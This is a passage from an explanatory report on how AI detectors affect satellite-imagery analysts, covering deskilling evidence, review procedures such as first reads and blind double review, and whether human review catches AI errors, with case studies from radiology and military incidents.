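Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were working without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If both results are right, using AI may get people into a habit of searching less carefully, more than it erodes their skill, and the habit may fade once they stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years.

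No comparable study of imagery analysts seems to exist. Even in medicine, Sánchez found direct evidence on clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The endoscopy results may also understate the risk for some imagery offices. An endoscopist steers the camera through the whole bowel whether the AI is on or off, so she keeps practising the search. An analyst whose office discards unflagged tiles never searches them, and she may work that way for years.

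### The case for handing over routine scanning

Many people who run imagery offices expect automation to make analysts better. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez reports the case that Susan Kalweit made as NGA's director of analysis. She divided analysts' work into four kinds, according to whether the location and the activity were known or unknown. Analysts might spend as much as half their time on known activity in known locations. They spent less than a tenth on unknown activity in unknown locations, the work she most wanted people to do.

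In a 40-hour week, that is up to 20 hours of familiar work and less than four hours of unfamiliar work. If software did half of the familiar work and analysts spent all the time saved on unfamiliar work, those four hours would become 14.

The argument for pre-screening goes beyond saving time, since software would also take over scanning mostly empty images, which people do badly. Analysts would get less practice at counting lorries but more at working out what an unfamiliar site is for, which is arguably the more valuable skill. On this view, the fourth premise is wrong because it covers only the skills that people stop using.

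Kalweit said that her analysts welcomed help with monitoring, change detection and identifying objects. They also wanted software to suggest alternative hypotheses that they could test, but they did not want a machine to tell them what an activity meant. Her case is therefore stronger for detectors than for tools that give finished conclusions.

The effect on analysts' judgement also depends on whether managers use the time saved to examine unfamiliar places, assign more flags to each analyst, or employ fewer analysts. A detector trained on known objects helps least with unfamiliar activity, so analysts would need to search well without it. In Futurism's *Pentagon Imagery Analysts Are Concerned That Machines Are Coming for Their Jobs*, Francisco Nix, who teaches imagery analysis, says that a good analyst needs years of experience and repetition. If analysts learn what ordinary ground looks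 like through routine scanning, taking it away could make them worse at noticing what is out of place. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Data that would decide the question

Kalweit's argument and the fourth premise lead to opposite predictions about how well analysts who have used a detector will search unfamiliar places without one.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring people's unaided performance in regular "AI-off" tests:

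drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

If an analyst finds 74 percent of targets in one test and 68 percent a year later, her drift is −6 percentage points a year. Drift alone wouldn't show that the detector caused the decline, because the second set of images might have been harder, or she might have been busier that month. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

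An office introducing a detector could deal with this by giving it first to a randomly chosen half of its teams. It would test all the teams without the detector at the start and again a year later, on images of familiar and unfamiliar places. It would also record the hours each team spent on unfamiliar activity. If the teams with the detector spent more time on unfamiliar places and searched them at least as well as the other teams, Kalweit's argument would look right. If they searched those places less well, the fourth premise would gain its first direct support from imagery work. Testing them again after a month without the detector would help show whether the decline came from habit or lost skill.

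To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 74 and 68 percent, such a trial would need each half of the office to judge about 900 images containing a target, for example 30 analysts judging 30 images each. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because analysts differ in ability. Both halves would also need to judge empty images, so that the office could compare false alarms as well as hits.

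New analysts need a separate comparison, because they have no earlier skill to lose. An office could train one group with the detector and another without it, then test both unaided.

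## Review procedures that keep the analyst's judgement independent

A trial of that kind takes a year or more. In the meantime, an office can change its review procedure, for example by hiding flags until an analyst has given her own answer. All such procedures take extra time, and none catches every kind of error.

### A first read before the flags appear

In an independent first read, the analyst searches an image and records her answer before the software shows her any flags. This keeps the flags from influencing her first search, and lets the office see later how often she changed her answer after seeing them.

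*Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) compared a detector's marks shown together with a mammogram and marks shown only after a radiologist had interpreted it. According to Kneusel and Mozer's summary, simultaneous marks made radiologists worse at finding masses and at telling malignant ones from benign ones, and the radiologists overlooked more of the unmarked masses. Delayed marks had little effect, good or bad. Detector quality also matters. In a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, radiologists did better with marks from a detector that found 90 percent of targets and made one false mark for every two images, but did worse with marks from weaker detectors.

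In a similar comparison reported by Kunar, twenty young adults without medical training judged 1,000 mammograms with marks shown immediately and 1,000 with marks shown after a first answer. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. Of the mammograms with cancer, 60 percent had marks on the cancer, 20 percent had marks on the wrong spot, and 20 percent had no marks.

People missed 21 percent of the cancers when they answered before seeing the marks and 29 percent when the marks appeared immediately. Answering first helped significantly only on mammograms where the mark was in the wrong place, and it made no significant difference when a cancer had no mark. When the mark was correct, people who answered first missed more cancers (11 percent versus 6 percent), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

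Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, so some may have been right by luck after believing a wrong mark. But answering first didn't increase false alarms on healthy mammograms, which it should have done if it had made participants more inclined to believe wrong marks.

With a better detector, first reads could do more harm than good. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 of 100 targets, and first reads lead analysts to miss an extra 5 percentage points of those 90, or 4.5 targets. To offset this, first reads would have to prevent analysts from missing almost half of the ten unflagged targets. Kunar suggests referring cases to another reader when marks appear after the first reading, which could recover some of the lost targets.

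An analyst may also search less thoroughly if she knows the detector's output is coming. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny specks in 100 artificial images, with and without computer marks shown afterwards. Eye tracking showed that they covered less of the image when they expected marks. They still found about as many of the unmarked targets, so this safety-net effect may do little harm.

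People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can still abandon it. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed the AI's wrong ratings almost as often when they gave their own rating first as when they saw the AI's first.

An analyst's first read is independent only if nothing reveals the detector's answer beforehand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed radiologists which examinations the AI had tagged as normal before they opened them. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. Pre-screening causes the same problem, because an analyst who receives only flagged tiles knows that the detector flagged every one. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in unflagged tiles and hide the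 scores.

Kunar's participants needed about 1.3 seconds for their first answer and 0.5 seconds for the second, but satellite images take far longer. In the pre-screening example, giving all 10,000 tiles a first read would take 40 to 100 analyst-days and cancel the time saved by the detector. First reads are therefore practical only for some tiles, and they can't recover a target that both the analyst and the detector miss.

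### Steps that make people think

A first read is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes a person think before accepting advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps: deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation, waiting for the recommendation to appear, and choosing whether and when to see it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best, so an office that chose by popularity would probably choose a less effective one.

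Ashktorab and colleagues tested 34 people, who each completed eight writing tasks. An AI drafted answers to employees' questions from a company document, and the participants corrected them. The forcing steps, which included reading the document first and forming their own answer, improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the AI made something up. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's wrong one to it, even when the two conflicted.

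An imagery analyst could do the same by writing "water tank, possibly a missile launcher" after seeing the detector's label. The report would still include her first judgement, but the reader couldn't tell that she had been confident in it. A form that asks for one final answer and a reason for any change would make this kind of hedging harder.

Forcing can also affect later work. Participants who had to come up with their own answers used more of the AI's text on tasks without that step, possibly to make up for the earlier effort.

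Letting people request the marks is a weaker form of forcing, because they can choose not to see them. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants requested the marks on only 34 percent of mammograms. They missed 32 percent of cancers, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared automatically, though their false alarms fell from 30 to 17 percent. Marks on request did better in the click-for-a-score mammography study mentioned earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *CAD on-demand improves reader interpretation* also reports this result, but Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study, which could explain the difference.

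People can also click through a forcing step without thinking. Kunar excluded one participant who, when marks were optional, gave more than 80 percent of their answers in under a fifth of a second. Such fast answers were common enough that she told participants in the next experiment to take their time. An office could lock the answer button for a few seconds, but this wouldn't ensure that the analyst uses the time to examine the image.

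A ten-second pause before accepting each of 500 flags adds about 83 minutes. The pause may help an analyst notice a wrong label, but it doesn't help with unflagged tiles if it appears only on flagged ones.

### Explanations and scene context

Explaining the detector's output can make analysts think less, even though it seems a more pleasant way to make them think. The explanation usually comes with the answer, so the analyst checks whether the two fit instead of first working out what the image shows. A plausible reason can make a wrong flag more convincing. Ray and colleagues tested highlights that often misled people in this way. Explanations also take time to read and can't help with a target the detector never flagged.

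Context about the scene gives the analyst evidence of her own. For a flagged shed, this might be older images, the weather when the satellite passed over, and what the owner has said about the site. She can use these to form a view without knowing how the detector works.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested the effect of giving people context in a simulated Mars landing. Online participants decided whether a probe should land, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Everyone saw charts of the proposed flight path. Some also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere, and some of that group had to answer questions about each. There were two experiments with 90 people each. In one, the AI was always right. In the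 other, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

When the AI was unreliable, participants who had context agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often, but those with the most context still accepted about 40 percent of them. Participants ended up agreeing with the perfect AI about 90 percent of the time, whether or not they had context.

The experiment gave context a good chance to help, because the weather information showed the conditions in which the AI failed. For a detector that confuses snow with new roofs, the equivalent would be a snow map, and a map of power lines would probably help much less. An office therefore needs to know something about its detector's errors before it can choose useful context.

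Participants reported more effort and mental demand with context. They had no time limit, but an analyst who spends two extra minutes on each of 500 flags needs almost 17 more hours. Having to rate each flight chart as good, bad or doubtful tended to make the task more frustrating. With the unreliable AI, this requirement also brought participants' first decisions closer to the right level of agreement with the AI, but not significantly.

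Context can mislead too. If an analyst reads that a site closed ten years ago, she may dismiss a correct flag on a new building there.

### A second analyst who works blind

A second analyst can catch the first one's mistakes if she makes different ones. Suppose each analyst finds 74 percent of targets. Together they overlook about 7 percent (0.26 × 0.26) if their misses are unrelated, but 26 percent if they always miss the same targets. Hiding the first analyst's answer from the second removes one source of shared mistakes, but both may still miss a roof because it is in shade. The detector's errors can also influence both analysts if they see its flags before they answer.

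Kunar describes earlier experiments in which two people searching the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs working in separate rooms improved because they were less inclined to answer "no cancer" when cancers were rare, while pairs working together became better at telling cancers from harmless tissue. Discussion may therefore also help, but it should come after both analysts have recorded their answers.

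When the two answers differ, someone has to settle the disagreement. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that such arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. If two analysts both accept a wrong flag on a water tank, the error never goes to arbitration.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the second reader can see the first reader's findings. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women with the first reader's boxes visible. The first reader was an AI in half the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. The table counts each review of one breast separately.

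| First reader's result | Reviews | What the second readers did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Rejected it in 193 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | Raised a new false alarm in 55 |

The second readers found 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the AI had found as first reader, a net gain of only seven. The second readers helped much more with false alarms, reducing them from 394 to 256. Telling them when the first reader was an AI raised the share of those reviews in which they corrected an error, from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

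Sossavi and colleagues had no group review the same mammograms blind, so their study can't show how much hiding the boxes would have helped. Some evidence suggests that hiding a colleague's opinion does little harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports a Dutch study in which radiographers, who take the X-rays, warned some radiologists about suspicious areas before reading began. These radiologists did not detect significantly more cancers than those who received no warnings.

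Blind review at least doubles the reading time for every tile it covers, and settling disagreements adds more. If the two analysts check only flagged tiles, they will also miss any target in an unflagged one.

### Known test images in the queue

An office can add images with known answers to an analyst's queue without telling her which they are. An unflagged image that contains a known target tests whether she still searches where the detector found nothing, and an empty image with a false flag tests whether she checks flags before accepting them.

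The earlier example of planted mammograms shows that such tests can measure misses in normal work, but not that planting images makes readers more careful.

Measuring one analyst's detection rate takes a long time. If she finds 37 of 50 planted targets, her estimated rate is 74 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 84 percent. If one tile in every 100 is a test, an analyst who searches 160 tiles a day needs about six working weeks to see 50 tests. The tests take only 1 percent of her time, though someone also has to prepare them.

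At that rate, the office would plant about 95 targets among the 9,483 unflagged tiles in the pre-screening example, where only two tiles contained a real target. So many planted targets could keep an analyst alert, or they could lead her to treat every find as another test. The office must also remove planted targets before anyone reports them or counts them as real activity.

The main limit of testing analysts with planted targets is that someone must already have identified the targets. An office can't plant an image of a new type of launcher that nobody there recognises. The tests also lose their value if analysts can tell which images are planted, for example because an image dated January shows trees in leaf.

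### Training on the detector's errors

Training can teach analysts where a detector tends to fail, so they check those cases more carefully. The nearest trial with working analysts is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. It tested whether 30 minutes of training helped 32 US intelligence analysts tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs, which is a different task from checking a detector's flags.

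In the training, an expert explained typical faults in AI-generated pictures, such as impossible hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows, using 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones as examples. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the training and about 40 different ones straight afterwards. Half the analysts saw one set first and half saw the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of training.

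Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72 percent. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points because analysts mistook fewer of them for fakes. The 4-point rise on AI-generated pictures was not significant. The analysts also got better at telling real pictures from fakes (discriminability, d′, rose by 0.36), so they hadn't simply become more willing to answer "real".

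Accuracy rose by about 40 points on portraits but did not change significantly on full-body pictures or groups. The researchers suggest that analysts had been looking for faults in hands and bodies, which portraits mostly don't show, and learned to look at skin and fine detail instead. If training on detector errors works similarly, lessons about snow-covered roofs may help only with snow.

Half an hour per analyst is a small commitment, totalling 16 hours for all 32. But the trial tested participants immediately, so it can't show whether the gain lasts. The researchers cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, in which the benefit faded over time. They also cite a study in which written checklists without examples made no significant difference to how well people spotted fakes. Analysts may therefore learn less from a list of the detector's weaknesses than from a set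 of images on which it failed.

The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study had training closer to the right kind. Before the study, they spent 30 minutes on ten sample cases and read a page about the AI's performance and common failures. They still overlooked 32 of the 52 missed cancers, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced that number. They corrected 63 percent of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those on benign masses. An office that keeps similar records could focus its training on the errors its analysts correct least often.

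It could also start with the least experienced analysts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false marks misled inexperienced readers most. Moderately experienced readers in that study correctly rated 18 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the marks and 14 with them.

Warning people that a detector is fallible is of limited help when targets are rare. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, when 10 percent of mammograms contained a mass, a strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Training also can't prepare analysts for errors that the office hasn't yet discovered.

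### How to spend 25 hours

Suppose 10,000 tiles contain 20 targets, and a detector has flagged 500 of the tiles, with one flag in each. The flags mark 16 of the targets. Two more are in flagged tiles but away from the flag, and the other two are among the 9,500 unflagged tiles.

In routine review, one analyst checks only the marked spots. She confirms 13 of the 16 correct flags, dismisses the other three, and accepts 24 of the 484 false ones. The office has another 25 hours available. Searching a tile takes three minutes and checking a flag takes one. People searching without flags find 74 percent of targets, as in the Sandia experiments, although they would probably find fewer when targets are this rare.

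| Plan | What 25 hours buy | Missed targets it can find | Expected extra finds | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reads | A search of all 500 flagged tiles before the flags appear | The two away from the flags | 1.5 | Targets in unflagged tiles |
| Blind double review of flags | A second check of all 500 flags, and 20 minutes to settle each of about 50 disagreements | The three real flags she dismissed | Up to 2.4 | Targets away from flags or in unflagged tiles, and mistakes both analysts make |
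| Sample of unflagged tiles | A search of 500 tiles chosen at random | The two in unflagged tiles, if the sample includes them | 0.08 | Any mistake on a flagged tile |

Double review finds the most targets here and could remove up to 23 of the 24 false alarms. These figures assume that the second analyst is as good as the first, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they settle every disagreement correctly. In practice, the analysts would share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

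The gain from first reads could also be smaller. If first reads made the analyst dismiss 5 percentage points more of the flags on real targets, as in Kunar's experiment, she would lose 0.8 of a target on average, and the net gain would be less than one target.

The random sample can show that the detector has started to fail, for example on a new kind of roof. With only two targets unflagged, the sample has an 8 percent chance of finding at least one, but with 40 unflagged, the chance would be about 80 percent. A single find among the 500 sampled tiles would suggest roughly 19 targets in all 9,500, or more if the search missed some. The office would then know that it needed to lower the threshold or retrain the detector.

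Even then, double review would be expected to find 2.4 targets directly, compared with 1.6 for the sample. The sample would find more only if more than about 60 targets were unflagged. But double review would not show that the detector was failing, so the sample is more useful in a new region or season. Double review is more useful where recent checks have found few unflagged targets.

The office could also split the hours between a partial second review and a search of unflagged tiles. A second analyst could check the 37 flags that the first analyst confirmed, mixed with 37 that the first one dismissed, without knowing which were which. Including time to settle about 27 disagreements, this would take around ten hours and could remove as many false alarms as the full double review, though it would recover few of the dismissed targets. The other 15 hours would be enough to search 300 unflagged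 tiles.

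## When human review works as a safeguard

All of these procedures assume that a person who checks a detector's output can catch its errors, and organisations often offer this assumption as a reassurance. However, a reviewer can't catch missed targets in images that nobody opens. Even when a reviewer sees a wrong flag, several things have to go right for them to catch the error.

### What a check depends on

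Suppose a detector raises 100 wrong flags in a week. An analyst can stop one only if she has time to examine it, the error is visible in the image, and she knows enough to recognise it. She must also trust her own reading over the detector's label, and her rejection must keep the flag from going further. The shares in this table are invented, but none looks alarming by itself.

| Condition | How often it holds | Wrong flags she can still stop |
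|---|---|---|
| She has time to examine the flag | 80% | 80 |
| The image on her screen shows the error | 90% | 72 |
| She knows enough to recognise it | 70% | 50 |
| The detector's label doesn't sway her | 80% | 40 |
| Her rejection takes effect | 95% | 38 |

The analyst stops 38 of the 100 flags. The other 62 go forward with a person's approval, which may make readers trust them more than raw flags. Because the shares multiply, fixing one condition has a limited effect; with unlimited time, for example, she would stop 48.

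Whether a reviewer can recognise an error depends on the kind of error as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a relief agency asks a logistics officer to check a damage map made from radar images. She will notice if a damaged building is marked in the middle of a lake, but she can't tell whether a bright patch in a town is rubble or a wall facing the satellite. If half of the false marks are bright patches in towns, she can't reliably catch more than half of all the false marks, however careful she is.

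The time needed to check a flag also depends on the type of error. An analyst can reject a flag on an intact roof in ten seconds by comparing the new image with last month's. If the detector has outlined a building correctly but labelled it "barracks", she may need an hour with old images and local records to find out that it became a school three years ago. If her office allows two minutes per flag, she is unlikely to have time to catch the second kind of error.

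The analyst also needs the raw image, which future satellites may not send. If a satellite runs its own ship detector and transmits only a small crop around each object it flags as a ship, an analyst can reject a crop that shows a rock, but she can't find a ship the detector missed. Pierson wants the United States to require processing on board satellites, partly so that they can filter images and transmit less. That would save time, but it would also make it impossible to audit unflagged images unless the satellite transmitted a random sample of the images it would otherwise discard.

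Analysts may have formal authority to reject a flag but find it hard to use. If an analyst can accept a flag with one key press but has to write a paragraph and find a supervisor to reject it, she will probably reject fewer than she should. A rejection must also reach the people who act. In late February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, attributes the strike mainly to two failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the target was a school, and its computer systems did not exchange data.

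The published accounts don't establish what part a detector or imagery played in that strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and other sources said people were at fault. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens to an analyst's finding than about AI.

Independence matters most when an organisation relies on several layers of approval. Suppose three people must approve a report about a suspected launcher, and each has an even chance of catching a wrong label. If all three examine the image and their mistakes are unrelated, the error gets past them one time in eight. If only the analyst examines the image and the other two read her summary, they may have no way to catch the error, in which case it gets through half the time.

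### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that false intelligence produced with AI had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The story has since become a standard example of failed human review, although the AI was a chatbot rather than a detector and none of the published accounts mentions satellite or drone imagery.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's sources said about how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to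 the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports.

According to CNN excerpts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials did not properly examine the report until just before the planned operation. By then, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

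| Who | What they reportedly did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Passed on the chatbot's answer without noticing the error | Whether the analyst compared it with the underlying intelligence |
| Commanders | Treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship | Whether anyone reviewed it before it circulated |
| Officials, just before the operation | Examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation | What made them look, and what gave the error away |

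This incident offers some support to both sides of the argument about human review. People caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, but only at the last possible stage, and the reporting gives no reason to think that a routine check would have caught it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, because officials found the error by looking at the underlying intelligence, and if the analyst could have done the same, this was overreliance. But Keating acknowledges that CNN didn't report exactly how the analyst used the AI. The analyst may have tried to check the answer, or may not have had access to everything the officials later examined.

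The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account of the near-boarding rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many such errors there were and how many AI-assisted reports were sound.

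The closest parallel in imagery work is a tool that gives written answers to questions about satellite images, because its reader also gets a conclusion without the evidence. The familiar format probably made the problem worse, since Schuler writes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A satellite image could hardly have settled the question, because it would have shown the ship and anything on deck but not what was in the hold.

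### Pierson's case for letting machines look first

Pierson thinks American intelligence agencies use too little automation, and that manual scanning should become an exception that somebody has to justify.

She argues that there is too much imagery for any workforce to examine unaided, and that computer vision is ready to sort it faster and more consistently than people can. Rivals already use it widely. In her account, China uses automated monitoring across many units and missions, accepting that individual systems may be less sophisticated than American ones, while Israel ties detection closely to military operations because it has too few analysts. She warns that if the United States keeps waiting for people to review images one by one, its commanders will make decisions later and with less information.

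Pierson gives institutional reasons why agencies haven't already changed. Secrecy rules keep developers from seeing the images they need to retrain models. Procurement offices approve a model as if it were finished software, so it goes out of date. Agencies reward analysts for their personal judgement, so analysts have reason to worry that they will be valued less if models screen the images first. Analysts are also personally accountable for conclusions that may lead to military action and have little doctrine on how to use a detector's confidence score, so they check everything by hand. Pierson calls this risk management and expects it to continue until the doctrine changes.

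She doesn't propose removing people. Her formula is "Machines see first. Humans decide."

Her premise about volume is hard to dispute. Her claim that the technology is ready needs more support, because she relies mainly on examples such as Project Maven and the war in Ukraine, which don't show what the detectors missed. Her distinction between institutional and technological problems is also less sharp than it seems. Secrecy is an institutional problem, but when it keeps developers from using images to retrain a detector, the analyst is left with one that will fail on newly camouflaged vehicles.

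Under Pierson's rule, the searches most likely to reveal a detector's blind spots would be the hardest to justify. An analyst usually needs a reason to suspect that something is there to justify a manual search, and she has no such reason when the detector misses it. An office could avoid this problem by not requiring justification for random audits. Pierson's proposal would then fit most of the evidence on pre-screening quite well.

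### Analysts as partners

*Human-On-The-Loop*, a 2020 article by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues (three NGA staff and one person from the research organisation MITRE), objects to systems in which people "simply validate the results". It describes such people as out of the loop, using a stricter definition than usual. It calls for people and machines to depend on each other throughout the work.

Their reason is that analysts build a mental picture of a place by looking at it repeatedly. An analyst who has followed a base for years knows which gate the lorries use and what the yard looks like before an exercise. She combines this knowledge with history, engineering and other intelligence to recognise faint signs of change. They argue that she will become less sensitive to those signs if a machine reduces the amount of imagery she examines.

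They compare analysts with London taxi drivers, who have more grey matter than bus drivers in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Drivers who depend on a navigation app learn fewer routes. The comparison illustrates the worry about overreliance but is weak evidence about imagery. The taxi drivers were also worse at forming some new spatial memories, so deep familiarity with one region may make it harder for an analyst to learn another.

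Arthur and colleagues agree with Pierson more than their language suggests, since both want machines to do repetitive work and people to supply context. They disagree about whether analysts can keep their judgement without scanning images themselves. Pierson treats scanning as labour that keeps analysts from their real job, while Arthur and colleagues think much of the skill comes from it. If Arthur and colleagues are right, an office that hands all its scanning to machines will eventually have people responsible for decisions they no longer know how to make. The colonoscopy studies give only mixed support for this worry.

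Hood (2023), another NGA researcher, tested a small part of the partnership idea in *The Devil You Don't Know*. Experienced professionals in his experiments were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation came with an AI's recommendations, whichever level they chose. They also disliked the AI less. People who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format kept changing. Hood therefore advises managers to standardise screens and to measure the accuracy of the person and the AI together, as well as the AI's own error rate. His results support giving analysts some control over the tool, but they don't show that analysts need to take part in every stage.

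### Review in name only

Critics of human oversight doubt that the person in the loop does much. Keating argues that most reviewers don't resemble Stanislav Petrov, the kind of reviewer people like to imagine. Petrov was a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors, and the computer's warning was false. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that suggested people to bomb in Gaza, although the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

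Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

An office can check for this problem if it knows roughly what share of its detector's flags are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are false and the reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are correct, the reviewers have caught only a tenth of the errors. A rejection rate far below the error rate shows that the review isn't working, though a rate that matches it wouldn't prove that the reviewers had rejected the right flags.

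Nominal review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If an analyst with 20 seconds per flag and no access to older images approves a wrong target, an inquiry can record human error and leave the queue and the software unchanged. According to The Maritime Executive, companies that adopt AI commonly insist that whoever delivers a product remains accountable for it. That rule is fair only if the person had a real chance to find the mistake.

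Arthur and colleagues raise the same problem without resolving it. They ask who would be to blame if a ship sank because an automatically updated chart contained an unknown error, and how people can keep both responsibility for such a system and the authority to override it.

The critics' examples are biased too, because reporters hear about failed reviews far more often than about wrong flags that an analyst rejected. In the Sandia letter searches, most participants rejected most false alarms. Reviewers can therefore catch wrong flags, at least when they have one marked object to judge and can see it well.

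### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

If a human reviewer is a safeguard, adding one to an AI should improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

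The differences here are in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems.

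In one experiment in the collection, an AI correctly classified 73 percent of hotel reviews as real or fake, people got 55 percent right, and the two together got 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the AI again got 73 percent right, but people got 81 percent and the two together got 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If this holds for imagery, an experienced analyst could improve a detector's results, while a trainee could make them worse.

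The same team has since built a self-updating version, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis (*AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone).

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
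| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

More capable AI has therefore not closed the gap. But the newer analysis left out simple predictive models and simulated systems, so it wouldn't include an experiment like Sandia's and is stronger evidence about chatbots than about detectors. Only 171 of its 1,955 results cover the comparison with the better of the two.

The paper's most useful finding for imagery work is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. The researchers treat this as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, too few to settle the question. Pre-screening divides the work this way if the detector searches and the analyst identifies what it finds, but not if both judge the same label.

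Some studies of visual search had more favourable results than the average. With the 95 percent accurate detector, Sandia's participants did better than both the detector alone and the people who worked without boxes. The Swedish breast-screening trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so its results can't show whether human review improved on the AI's decisions.

When targets are rare, adding an analyst can mean finding fewer of them but making a larger share of reports correct. At the higher threshold in the pre-screening example, the detector alone flags 18 of 20 targets and 499 empty tiles. If an analyst confirms 17 of the real flags and accepts 25 of the false ones, together they find one target fewer than the detector alone. But 17 of their 42 reports are correct, compared with 18 of 517 for the detector alone, a list few commanders or relief managers could use.

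Average accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes six correct lorry labels and corrects one school mislabelled as a barracks. There are now five fewer correct labels, but in a targeting office her review was still worthwhile because the error she corrected was more serious. A better detector makes it harder for her to raise average accuracy, but catching serious errors remains a reason to employ her. The office should therefore judge her by the serious errors she catches, which average scores don't show.

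### What the rules require

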